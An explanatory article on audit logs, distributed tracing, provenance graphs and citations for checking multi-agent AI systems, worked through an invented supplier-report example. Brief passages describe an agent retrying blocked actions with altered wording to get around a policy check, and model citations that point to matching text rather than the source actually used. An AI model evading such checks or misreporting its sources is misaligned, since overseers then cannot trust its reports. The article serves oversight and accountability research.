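# Audit logs and source citations in AI agent systems

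## What an agent's log and its citations record

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) carries out a task over several steps, choosing actions and using tools such as search engines, databases and calculators. Audit logs and source citations are two ways to check an agent's work afterwards. An audit log is a protected record of what the agent did. A citation links a statement in the agent's output to whatever is supposed to support it. The two overlap less than one might expect, and people who build and study agents disagree about how much of each to keep.

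### Agents, runs and traces

Unlike a chatbot answering a single question, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the system plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The language model does the planning and writes requests for action as text. Software around the model, called the harness, carries out those requests and returns the results as new text, so the model never accesses a database directly. This makes record-keeping convenient, because the requests and results pass through ordinary software that can record them.

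A run is one execution of an AI agent system, from the user's request to the final output, and a tool call is one request by an agent to a program outside the model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of a handful of calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with subordinate agents or parallel branches. A run uses and produces artefacts: prompts, retrieved documents, tool outputs, files, messages and drafts. The recorded steps and artefacts make up the run's trace. A transcript is the trace of a single agent, laid out in reading order. A trace becomes an audit log only when someone keeps and protects it so that people other than its maker can rely on it.

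### An invented example: the supplier report

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent system for a short report on a supplier. A planner agent divides up the job, a researcher agent collects the figures, and a writer agent turns the researcher's notes into a page of text. The researcher finds the supplier's annual filing, works out the percentage fall in revenue, and passes it to a calculation tool with the percentages for four other companies in the same trade. The finished page contains three claims, meaning single statements that can each be true or false on their own.

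| Claim | Wording in the report | Citation | Origin | The facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Revenue | Revenue fell 12% | The annual filing | The filing's figures, 50 million and then 44 million | The supplier later restated the 44 million as 46 million, so revenue fell 8% |
| 2. Ranking | The fall is the second steepest among five peers | None | The calculation tool, which received falls of 15%, 12%, 10%, 5% and 2% | With 8% in place of 12%, the supplier comes third |
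| 3. Lawsuit | A customer is suing the supplier | None | The model's memory, meaning its training and no document in the run | Unknown until someone checks the court records |

The delegation chain is the sequence from user through agents and tools that led to an action. For the ranking, it runs from the manager to the planner, the researcher, and then the calculation tool. No step obviously failed, and the tool calculated correctly, but the figure it used was wrong.

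### What goes into a log

Logs vary widely in what they contain. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared logging methods partly by what they record: the identity and state of each agent, the inputs and results of each operation, timings and costs, any reasoning the agent exposes, and the permissions under which it acted. A method can record one of these in detail and omit another. For example, a log of the supplier run that held only timings and costs would show that the calculation tool ran, and for how long, but not which five numbers it received.

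*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a format for the log of one agent session. The log contains an identifier, the name and version of the product running the agent, and a timeline in which every event has its own identifier, a kind and a time. Events include the user's prompt and stretches of the model's reasoning. A tool call is recorded as two events with a shared identifier, one before the tool runs, containing the arguments, and one after, containing the result. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, do not report the design in operation, so the paper shows what a log could contain more than what logs do contain. The name of the model is optional, and so is the field linking a session to the one that started it. The researcher agent's log could therefore satisfy the format and still contain no trace of the planner.

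*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research system that records at a lower level. It keeps the complete text assembled before every call to the model, the request as sent to the model's provider, every tool definition and tool call, and every change to files in the workspace. A researcher can then see what the agent was given at each step instead of guessing from the output. The system also stores both the model name requested and the one the provider reports, because the same name may not always refer to the same underlying model. These names could be the most useful entry in the log for the lawsuit claim, because a claim from a model's memory has no source document and the model version is the closest substitute.

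More detail does not always mean better evidence, and logged reasoning is probably the clearest example. A log may contain pages of the agent's reasons for each move. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace evidence through agent runs, points out that the model generated this text too. It is not an observation of the computation that led to the answer. A model can cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored note it never mentions.

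### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Suppose the manager drops the supplier because of the report, and the supplier complains. Someone then has to establish what went wrong and who is responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the goal of accountability from the property of auditability and the process of auditing. A system is accountable when an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and assign responsibility where it did not. It is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing means reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

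Their running example is an office agent that looks up customer records, queries an outside service, and then writes and sends an email in an employee's name. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed confidential details. The log might contain only the database query and the sent email, and it would look complete even if a policy check had blocked a different email first and a person had then approved the agent's second attempt, with altered content. Every entry would be true, but an auditor could not tell whether the run was clean or the agent had worked around a rule.

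This is why Nian and colleagues do not accept observability (traces and dashboards that let an operator watch a system) as a substitute for auditability. They divide auditability into five dimensions, from recovering individual actions to protecting the evidence. Other definitions differ in emphasis. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during the run and after it. It advises developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) counts organisational as well as technical processes among the features that allow an audit. Under that wider definition, a firm with perfect logs would arguably fall short if it had no arrangement for anyone outside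 to read them.

Nian and colleagues also hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This nearly follows from their definition of accountability as something an auditor achieves from evidence. A rule making the purchasing firm liable for whatever its agents do would assign responsibility without any log. But it would not show whether the researcher agent, the calculation tool or the writer agent had introduced the error, which the firm would need to know to prevent the next one.

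### Influence and support

Provenance is the set of recorded relations that show where an artefact or claim came from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues represent a run as a graph in which arrows for nine types of relation connect artefacts and steps. The full graph describes how the run went, and they derive from it a smaller one that covers only evidence. They keep the two apart because they distinguish influence from support, and most of the disagreement over logs and citations comes from this distinction.

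Something in a run influences the output if it changed the output, which can be tested by removing it, running the system again and comparing the results. A source supports a claim if it gives good reason to accept the claim. A person can check this by comparing the source with the claim, without knowing anything about the run. For example, a filing can support a revenue figure even if no agent opened it. This distinction predates the current generation of agents. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "corroborative" for attributions that compare a source's content with the output, and notes that these would stay valid if a different model had written the same words. *ContextCite* (2024) reserves "contributive" for the sources that cause a model to generate a statement.

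A source can easily influence a report without supporting its claims. Suppose the researcher agent's first search finds an anonymous blog post calling the supplier shaky, and the planner orders the peer comparison because of it. Without the post, the report would not include the claim that the supplier ranks second, but the post gives no reason to believe that claim. Wang, Zhang and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a tool's output changes a decision without justifying it. In their scheme, the correct record marks the decision as dependent on the output but does not mark the output as support.

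When a cited source supports an answer but did not influence it, the problem is harder to spot because the citation looks correct. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a small open model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words from the model's answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still among the passages. On three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, the citations for between 9% and 15% of the model's cited sentences moved in this way. On a fourth set, drawn from the web, about 3% did. The experiment shows that citations can follow matching words, and so a correct citation need not record how the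 model reached its answer. However, it does not directly observe which passage the model originally drew on, and a model of 7 billion parameters with its passages fixed in advance differs substantially from a current research agent.

Nobody can reconstruct the run from the evidence either. A second system might reach the same revenue claim with a single agent, no planner and no search, because the manager pasted in a link to the filing. The claim, the filing and the way the filing supports the claim would be identical, but the log would be quite different. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that, for their graphs, many different runs share one evidence view.

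A more detailed log also cannot establish whether a source supports a claim. Someone has to judge that from the content, against a standard set beforehand for how strong the reason must be. Even a source's influence on the output is mostly not recorded in the log. The harness can record that it supplied ten passages to a step, but finding out which of them mattered generally requires re-running the step with a passage removed, or tracking the flow of information some other way. On this argument, money spent on logging every token would be better spent on assessing support and testing influence.

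### The same report, read three ways

With the answer alone, the manager can check little more than whether the page is consistent with itself. The claim about the lawsuit reads just as confidently as the revenue figure. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about testing agents, where two runs can produce identical outputs but differ in ways that matter. For example, a coding agent that fixes a bug may have understood the fault, or it may have copied the patch from the project's history.

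With the citations alone, the manager can open the filing and find 50 million and 44 million, a fall of 12%. The citation is accurate and the source supports the claim, but the claim is wrong. Only the restatement shows the error, and no citation points to the restatement. In the vocabulary of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the restatement "invalidates" the claim, which marks it as no longer usable but keeps it in the record. Neither the ranking nor the lawsuit has a citation, so the manager can't tell that the ranking came from a calculation anybody could repeat, while the lawsuit came from nothing in the run.

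An investigator with a full log can find out things that neither of those readers can. The log contains the five percentages that went into the calculation tool, so the investigator can see that the ranking depends on the 12% and will have to change with it. The log also contains the time at which the researcher agent fetched the filing. By comparing that time with the date of the restatement, the investigator can tell whether the agent missed a correction or fetched the filing before there was one, which makes a large difference to who is at fault. The lawsuit first appears in the log in the writer agent's draft, which suggests that the model supplied it from memory. But the log would look the same if the researcher agent had read about the lawsuit in a document that the harness failed to record. To find out whether the lawsuit exists, or whether 44 million was still the right figure, the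 investigator has to look outside the run.

### Three views of what to keep

One view is that developers should record every action, since nobody knows in advance which step an investigator will need. A second is that they should attach a source to every claim, since most readers want to know whether the report is right and have little interest in how the agents made it. A third is that they should record less, because full traces cost money and collect private material that somebody has to protect. The choice depends on whether citations support their claims, whether outsiders can trust the records, and whether investigators can find what they need in them.

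## The case for recording every action

People who delegate work usually keep some means of checking it. Employers review their staff, shareholders receive audited accounts, and citizens can ask for the records of government decisions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) uses comparisons like these to argue that societies need similar information about AI agents, which can take several consequential steps before any person notices. The case for comprehensive logging builds on this argument, and its central point is that someone has to record an agent's actions as they happen because nobody can make the record later.

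Nian and colleagues compare what people can learn about an agent at different stages. Before deployment, they can inspect its code and settings but not its behaviour. During a run, software placed between the model and its tools can observe each action and write a protected entry about it. After the run, investigators have only the evidence that survived, so they cannot recover information that was left out of the log and left no trace elsewhere.

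Running the program again often works as a way to investigate an error in ordinary software, but it is less reliable for an agent because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) lists the resulting lack of repeatability as an obstacle to tracing an agent's decisions and auditing its compliance. The world also changes between runs. If the researcher agent in the supplier example fetched the annual filing before the restatement, a second run a month later might well fetch the corrected one and produce a correct report. The purchasing firm would still not know what its agents did in the run that led to the supplier's complaint.

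### How the demand grew

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. Activity logs are one of their three ways to increase it, along with agent identifiers and real-time monitoring. A log would contain certain inputs and outputs, including the agent's tool calls and their results, and could also record how the agent manages its memory. The company running the agent and the company providing a tool could each keep a log. The agent company's log may be more useful for understanding how the tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's log may show more about the tool's own impacts.

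Some harms take a long time to appear. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, hires some, and then studies how they perform. A bias in its choices might become visible only across many firms and several years, perhaps after the agent has gone out of use, so its logs would have to be kept beyond that point. But Chan and colleagues want the level of detail to depend on the risk, and they present logging as an option for further study rather than immediate adoption. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) is firmer, calling adequate visibility a priority for both developers and regulators.

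*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends activity logs for each component of an agent system, because investigators may find the fault in any of them. These logs would include the user's original prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, and whatever the tools returned. Developers could store complete logs for a default period and extend that period when an incident needs more investigation.

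*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) extends the demand for records to the organisation around the system. It imagines a bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage to a customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was answering customers that day, with which instructions and settings, and who had approved it for that use. In many firms this information is spread across configuration files, testing software and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose a single chronological, tamper-evident record that covers the model's whole life, from its training data to its operation, and places human decisions next to technical events. They also point to Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which will require providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging. Their software shows that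 such a record is feasible, but they leave the study of how auditors would use it to later research.

The bank could learn a lot about the model from that record, but little about a particular run. As Nian and colleagues point out, its event types include the start of fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) and the completion of a deployment, but not the tool calls, handovers and retries that make up an agent's conduct. They call instead for recording what they term policy-relevant actions: tool calls, outside requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations.

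By July 2026 this demand was part of an international statement of research priorities, agreed in Singapore by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists auditability as one of ten principles. It makes agent developers responsible for building the logging and giving users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers must adapt the logging to their setting and protect it. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software must keep the records coherent. The report calls its findings exploratory, so it is better evidence of what experts agree on than of whether such logs work.

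In these proposals, "every action" means every action with consequences, recorded in enough detail for someone else to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues exclude the model's internal states, and Ojewale and colleagues do not want to preserve every low-level setting.

### The fields of a useful record

The proposals share enough fields to form a common list. The table fills in those fields for one entry from the supplier run, the researcher agent's call to the calculation tool.

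| Field | Entry for the ranking calculation | What an investigator could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | The researcher agent | Whether the researcher or the writer made the call |
| Requester | The planner agent, on behalf of the purchasing manager | Why the call happened at all |
| Model and prompt version | The model's name and version, and version 7 of the researcher's instructions | Whether a later update has already removed the fault |
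| Tool | The calculation tool | What kind of operation took place |
| Full arguments | 15%, 12%, 10%, 5% and 2% | That the ranking depends on the 12% |
| Result | Second of five | Whether the writer reported the ranking correctly |
| Time | 3 March, 14:06 | Whether the call came before or after the restatement |
| Approval | None required | Whether the agent skipped a check |
| Outcome | Completed at the first attempt; ranking passed to the writer | Whether the call failed, and what happened next |

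A log has to record the complete arguments of each action. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes a call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back. Nobody can reconstruct the action from such a log, even though the log includes an entry for it.

The prompt version matters because an agent's behaviour can change greatly while the model stays the same. A developer who rewrites the researcher's instructions on Tuesday may cause a fault that appears on Wednesday. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want firms to treat prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety rules as versioned assets, so that each change has a recorded date and author.

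The result of an action (what the tool returned) is easy to confuse with its outcome (what became of the action). An email program can return "accepted" for a message that never arrives, or a calculation can succeed but be ignored by the writer. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists error codes among the data a log can hold, and these are often the quickest way to find a call that went wrong.

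### Refusals, retries and approvals

A log that keeps only successful calls can hide the reason for a mistake. Suppose the researcher agent first requested the supplier's annual filing from a filings database, but the request failed because the firm's subscription had lapsed. The agent then fetched an older copy, with the uncorrected figure of 44 million, from a data vendor's archive. A log of successful calls would show only the fetch from the archive, and a reader would probably conclude that the agent had been careless. If the log also includes the failed request, the reader can see that the agent tried a better source first. The firm should renew its subscription, and perhaps stop agents from falling back on the archive without reporting it.

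Refusals also show when an agent keeps attempting actions it isn't allowed to take. One blocked call followed by a different approach may be sensible persistence, but six blocked calls with slightly altered wording look more like an attempt to get around a rule. The final, successful call can be identical in both cases, which was the problem with the office agent's email in Nian and colleagues' example.

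An approval moves part of the responsibility from the software to a person, so leaving one out of the log can put the blame in the wrong place. Ojewale and colleagues treat human decisions as separate events. An approval permits something, a waiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation states that a requirement has been met, such as a complete evaluation. Each entry names the person who decided and gives the reasons, the scope of the decision, and any conditions. For an agent, the scope may matter most. If the manager approved the second draft of the supplier report and the writer agent then changed a paragraph, marking the final version "approved" would be misleading. The entry needs to identify the exact text the manager saw.

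Some evidence suggests that recording these events is practical. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a tool from their own group that intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and records each outcome as a distinct state. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. This addresses concerns about speed, but not about storage or privacy. Aegis also does not fully capture the chain of agents behind a request, which is often what an investigator most wants to know.

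### The five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues work out how good a log has to be by starting from the verdict that an audit should produce. The verdict covers an action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. Each part needs a different kind of evidence, so they define five dimensions, with two metrics for each.

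| Dimension | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate: the share of relevant actions about which the record preserves at least one field | Record fidelity: for each recorded action, the share of necessary fields that the record preserves, averaged over all recorded actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of the run's segments that the record reveals | Gap burden: the total length of the segments it does not reveal, in steps or in time |
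| Policy checkability | Structural policy decidability rate: the share of rules for which the record yields "comply" or "violate" | Audit detection latency: the time from a violation until the record is sufficient to establish it |
| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness: the share of relevant actions whose whole responsibility chain is recoverable | Attribution chain depth: the average length of chain that is recoverable, counting back from whatever carried out the action |
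| Evidence integrity | Integrity strength: a four-level scale, from no protection to digital signatures | Verification cost: the time needed to check the protection of the whole record |

The necessary fields of an action are the smallest set from which someone could reconstruct its effect on the outside world. A segment is an unbroken stretch of steps in the same phase of the run, such as research or approval. The record reveals a segment only if a reader can infer both that it happened and which phase it belonged to.

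An agent run counts as auditable if it reaches a threshold on the first metric in every row and on record fidelity, and if its gap burden stays below a limit. The remaining metrics measure how slow or laborious an audit would be, and a run can score badly on them and still be auditable. The thresholds depend on the deployment, and Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on how to set them, so a purchasing firm cannot yet use the definition to judge whether its own logs are good enough.

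They argue that all five dimensions are necessary because each can fail while the others hold. For example, a log might contain every action in full and still be worthless because anyone could have edited it. Their argument that no sixth dimension is needed is weaker, and they concede that they have no formal proof of it. They derived the list from the verdict they chose, which doesn't cover whether an action caused the harm. Ojewale and colleagues state that an audit trail establishes a sequence of events without showing that one led to another. A supplier suing for lost business would need to show both the sequence of events and that the action caused the loss.

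### Scoring the supplier run

Suppose the purchasing firm's run had ten relevant actions, including the refusal and the approval, and the log covers eight of them.

| | Action | Phase | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner gives the research task to the researcher | Planning | Yes |
| 2 | Researcher searches the web | Research | Yes |
| 3 | Researcher asks the filings database for the filing, and the database refuses | Refusal | No |
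| 4 | Researcher fetches an older copy from the archive | Fallback | Yes, as an ordinary fetch |
| 5 | Researcher fetches figures for the four peers | Research | Yes |
| 6 | Researcher calls the calculation tool | Research | Yes |
| 7 | Planner gives the writing task to the writer | Planning | Yes |
| 8 | Writer saves the draft | Writing | Yes |
| 9 | Manager approves the draft | Approval | No |
| 10 | Writer emails the report to the purchasing committee | Delivery | Yes |

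The action coverage rate is 8 out of 10, or 0.8.

Record fidelity is the share of an action's necessary fields that the log contains, averaged over the recorded actions. Suppose that each action needs five fields: the acting agent, the tool or recipient, the arguments, the result and the time. The log lacks the results of all eight recorded actions, and it also lacks the arguments for the web search and for the peers' figures. Six actions therefore have four fields out of five and two have three out of five, so the fidelity is 0.75. Dividing the total fields present by the total needed, 30/40, gives the same answer here because every action needs the same number of fields. When the numbers are unequal, the two methods can give different results. If the log has both of the fields one action needs and four of the eight another needs, the fidelity is 0.75, although the log contains only six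 of the ten fields.

The run has nine segments because actions 5 and 6 share one. The log shows six of them, so phase coverage is about 0.67 and the gap burden is three steps. The archive fetch counts towards action coverage but not phase coverage, because nothing in the log identifies it as a fallback.

Now suppose that the firm has four rules:

- Agents may send reports only to company addresses.
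- The researcher must request a filing before the writer saves a draft.
- A ranking must compare at least five companies.
- A person must approve each report before an agent sends it.

The log is enough to decide the first three, from the email's recipient, the order of the requests and the calculation's arguments. The fourth is undecidable because the log contains nothing about approval. The decidability rate is therefore 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Attribution completeness is zero, because the manager who asked for the report isn't recorded in the log, so no chain leads back to them.

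Calculating these scores requires knowing all ten actions, but an investigator who has only the log sees eight, with no sign that two are missing. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with phases, since their metric cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. The metrics are therefore probably most useful for testing a logging system in advance, on staged runs where the testers know what the agents did.

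A high score can also hide a serious gap. Coverage is 0.8, but the two missing actions are the refusal that explains the wrong figure and the approval that determines who is responsible for it. The decidability rate also depends on which rules the firm has. If the firm adds a fifth rule about what tools return, the rate falls to 0.6, although the log has not changed.

### One missing field

Nian and colleagues prove a result about structural policies, their term for rules that a program can check. Each rule needs certain fields, and certain steps in the run could supply evidence for it. For the approval rule, the steps are the approval and the sending of the report. If a necessary field is missing from everything the log contains about the relevant steps, the rule is undecidable, because an auditor must be able to recover every necessary field from at least one of those steps. Combining the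 records cannot supply a field that is missing from all of them.

The supplier log has no field for results. Even if the firm extended it from eight entries to eight million, an auditor couldn't check whether agents stop when a tool returns an error, whether they use filings that a database has marked as out of date, or whether they pass on personal data that a search returned. For any rule about what tools return, the auditor can report neither compliance nor a violation.

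One argument for recording every action is that the people who design a log cannot know which rules will matter later. A court or a new regulator may ask a question that nobody at the firm anticipated, and the answer may depend on a field that somebody left out to save space.

That reasoning is sound but limited, because the result concerns the kinds of fields in a log and not the number of entries. The purchasing firm could make its fourth rule decidable by recording only approvals. The result therefore supports careful log design at least as strongly as it supports comprehensive logging. Nian and colleagues themselves suggest recording selectively, with fields chosen to fit the policies, as one way to limit costs.

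Even a log with the right fields can hide a violation if entries are missing. Suppose the firm had forbidden its agents to contact the filings database once the subscription lapsed. Every entry in the log names the tool or recipient, so a program can check the rule. But the request that broke it is one of the two missing actions, so the program reports compliance. When a rule forbids something, a finding of compliance is only as reliable as the log is complete. Programs of this kind cannot check some rules at all. Nian and colleagues give the example of a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer, which depends on what the words mean and what the recipient already knows.

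Even a log with no missing entries or fields can mislead readers about what its entries refer to. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) examines record systems that declare one rule for when two records concern the same thing but apply another. This can happen even when every record is correct and the log contains no contradiction. In the supplier run, the software might give a filing a new identifier whenever its text changes. The original and the restated version would then appear as two unrelated documents, and a check that agents use the latest version of each filing would pass even if an agent used the original. The paper is theoretical, but the problem seems quite likely in systems that combine records from several firms.

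### The scan of six projects

Nian and colleagues argue that agent systems do not yet keep good records. Part of their evidence is a scan of six prominent open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scanner, Agent Audit, checks a project's code for known kinds of security weakness. It reported 617 findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it, which can let an attacker run commands or extract data.

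These findings are about security, and any conclusion about auditability is an inference from them. Nian and colleagues reason that a system with unchecked tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions, and that a system whose agents do not authenticate each other cannot support the assignment of responsibility. This is partly right, since an attacker who can run commands may also be able to alter the log. But a tool's security does not determine what it logs, and even a tool that accepts dangerous input can record that input in full. The scan did not measure whether any of the six projects logs its actions, keeps the arguments or notes approvals. Nian and colleagues call their count of security weaknesses a lower bound, but it is not a lower bound on the number of gaps in a log.

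The count is uncertain. The scanner placed only 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it produced 680 findings and automatically classed 615 as likely false alarms, mostly because it had flagged deliberate design choices as defects. The false alarm rate may be lower for the six projects, but the OpenClaw scan is a good reason not to rely on the total of 617. The scanner also comes from the same research group, and the sample contains no commercial systems, which may keep better records than public code suggests.

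In a direct test, a deployed agent system would carry out tasks in which the testers know every action and violation, and an auditor would be given only the log. Nian and colleagues say they have not yet run such a test on any system.

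## How the records of several agents are joined

A run with several agents often leaves several logs. The planner, researcher and writer in the supplier example could run on different machines and use software from different makers, and each could keep a perfect log of its own work. The delegation chain could still be missing, because no single log has to record the links between agents that make up the chain.

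Suppose the researcher agent worked on three suppliers in one afternoon. Its log contains three complete sessions, each ending in a page of notes. The writer's log begins with a page of notes and ends with a report. Neither log records which research session led to which report. An investigator could probably match three sessions to their reports by time and wording, but this would work much less well with hundreds of sessions an hour, or if the planner shortened the notes before passing them on.

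Separate logs can also make an error look like nobody's fault. The researcher's log shows that the 12% came from correct arithmetic, and the writer's log shows that the writer received the figure as an input and copied it faithfully. The survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from Jan and colleagues, that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how the agents' interaction caused a harm even when every agent keeps a good log.

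Engineers can add the missing links by using distributed tracing to record which step called which, or a provenance graph to record which artefact came from which.

### Distributed tracing

Engineers developed distributed tracing for systems in which one user request triggers requests to many programs. The software that receives the manager's request creates a random identifier for the whole run. Each step, called a span, gets its own identifier, a start time, an end time and some descriptive fields. When one step calls another, it sends the run identifier and its own span identifier with the request. The receiving program labels its span with the same run identifier and stores the caller's span identifier as the parent. Each program can then send its spans to storage separately and in any order, because anyone with the full set can use the parent identifiers to rebuild the tree of steps.

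In the supplier run, every span would have the same run identifier, and the parents would look like this:

| Step | Span | Parent | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner handles the manager's request | A1 | None | `invoke_agent` |
| Researcher gathers the figures | B1 | A1 | `invoke_agent` |
| Filings database refuses a request | B2 | B1 | `execute_tool` |
| Archive supplies an older copy | B3 | B1 | `execute_tool` |
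| Calculation tool ranks the five falls | B4 | B1 | `execute_tool` |
| Writer drafts the report | C1 | A1 | `invoke_agent` |

An investigator who starts from the calculation can follow the parent links from B4 to B1 to A1. The chain reaches the manager only if the planner's span also records who made the request.

The operation names in the table come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains a common format for this kind of data. Its conventions for generative AI specify names for each kind of step and field, so that tools from different makers can read the same trace. They also distinguish agents that run in the same process as their caller from remote agents, for which the caller has to send the identifiers with the request.

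A trace can follow these conventions and still make a poor audit log. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only two fields in every `invoke_agent` span, the names of the operation and the model's provider. Programs should add identifiers for the agent and the conversation when available. Messages and standing instructions are opt-in, so by default the supplier trace would show when the planner called the writer but not the notes it passed on. The conventions also list the fields that matter for sampling, the practice of keeping only some traces. Sampling is useful to an engineer who wants to know why a service is slow, but it may discard the one run the purchasing firm needs to investigate a complaint.

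The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development" and moved them to their own repository in June 2026. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. According to a history by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and version 1.39 added conventions for tool calls through the Model Context Protocol. A firm whose agents follow different versions may have to translate field names before it can search its traces. The abstract of a talk at Observability Summit North America (2026) describes adoption as uneven.

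Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, so requests sent through it have to carry the identifiers. A proposal on the MCP website places them in the request's metadata, under a key called `traceparent`, whose value combines the run identifier and the caller's span identifier. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the protocol's software kit for Ruby passes this key through unchanged, but developers have to connect it to a tracing system themselves. If the developer of the archive's tool doesn't do this, the trace ends when the request reaches the archive. Messages that agents exchange outside the approved channels may have no identifiers.

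In the supplier case, even a complete tree doesn't show that the writer's 12% came from the researcher. The planner called both agents, so both spans have the planner as their parent, and no parent link runs between them. A reader could guess where the figure came from by looking at the order of events, but would have to open the messages to be sure.

### Entities, activities and agents

A provenance graph can record how the figure moved. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general model for such graphs. It has three kinds of node: entities, such as documents and figures; activities, which are the processes that use or produce entities; and agents, which are responsible for activities. An agent in PROV can be a person or an organisation as well as a program, so the purchasing manager is one too.

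Labelled arrows connect the nodes, each pointing from a result back to its origin. For example, an activity `used` an entity, and an entity `wasGeneratedBy` an activity. An agent may have `actedOnBehalfOf` another agent, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that this relation corresponds exactly to the delegation chain. To recover the chain, a program starts at the agent that carried out an action and follows the `actedOnBehalfOf` arrows until there are no more.

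Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared PROV with the nine relations in their own scheme for agent runs. They take three relations from PROV unchanged, including "use" and "generate". Another four, including "trigger" and "invalidate", have weaker equivalents in PROV. The remaining two, "support" and "contradict", have no equivalent. A standard PROV graph can therefore show that a report came from a filing, but not whether the filing supports it.

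### PROV-AGENT

In *PROV-AGENT* (2025), Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues at Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories extend PROV to AI agents. Experiments at these US laboratories can combine instruments, simulations and agents. Some agent frameworks already kept prompts and responses, but usually apart from the records of the rest of the experiment, so it was hard to trace an agent's mistake into later results.

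PROV-AGENT makes the AI agent a subtype of PROV's agent and adds two kinds of activity, tool executions and model calls. A model call uses a prompt and a model, recorded with its provider, name and settings, and generates a response. An existing PROV relation, `wasInformedBy`, links each tool execution to the model calls that informed it. The same graph includes ordinary tasks such as simulations, the data they used, the machine they ran on, and measurements such as processor load. A reader can therefore trace a final result back through an agent's prompt to a sensor reading.

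Souza and colleagues built the capture software into Flowcept, an open-source system for recording scientific workflows. When an MCP server (a program that offers tools to agents) starts up, the software creates a node for the agent. The developer adds a one-line marker to the code of each tool, and Flowcept then records the tool's inputs and outputs every time it runs. This is straightforward because MCP tools have well-defined inputs and outputs. A separate wrapper around the language model records the prompts and responses, along with the model's name and settings. A central service merges all these records into one database. A tool without the marker, or a model call that bypasses the wrapper, would be missing from the graph. The software stores only an identifier and a name for the agent, although the data model also allows details such as the versions of its tools.

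The researchers evaluated the system on a design for an automated metal 3D printer. Sensors beside the printer collect data on each layer. A supercomputer runs a physics model that predicts the results of different settings for the next layer, and another program scores them. An agent then uses GPT-4o, a cloud-hosted language model, to choose the settings. Each choice affects the next, so one bad decision could affect thousands of layers. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the researchers ran their example queries on a workflow that imitates the real one.

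| Query about the printer | The equivalent for the supplier report |
|---|---|
| What is the full history of a decision, back to the first input? | Which searches, documents and messages lie behind the report? |
| What did the agent decide for layer 2, from which options, and with what reasoning? | Which sources could the researcher have used, and what reason did it give for its choice? |
| What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision? | What did the writer's model receive and return when the lawsuit first appeared? |
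| How did a decision affect later steps? | What happened to the 12% after the researcher passed it on? |
| Where did wrong data come from, and where did it spread? | Which document produced the 12%, and which other claims depend on it? |

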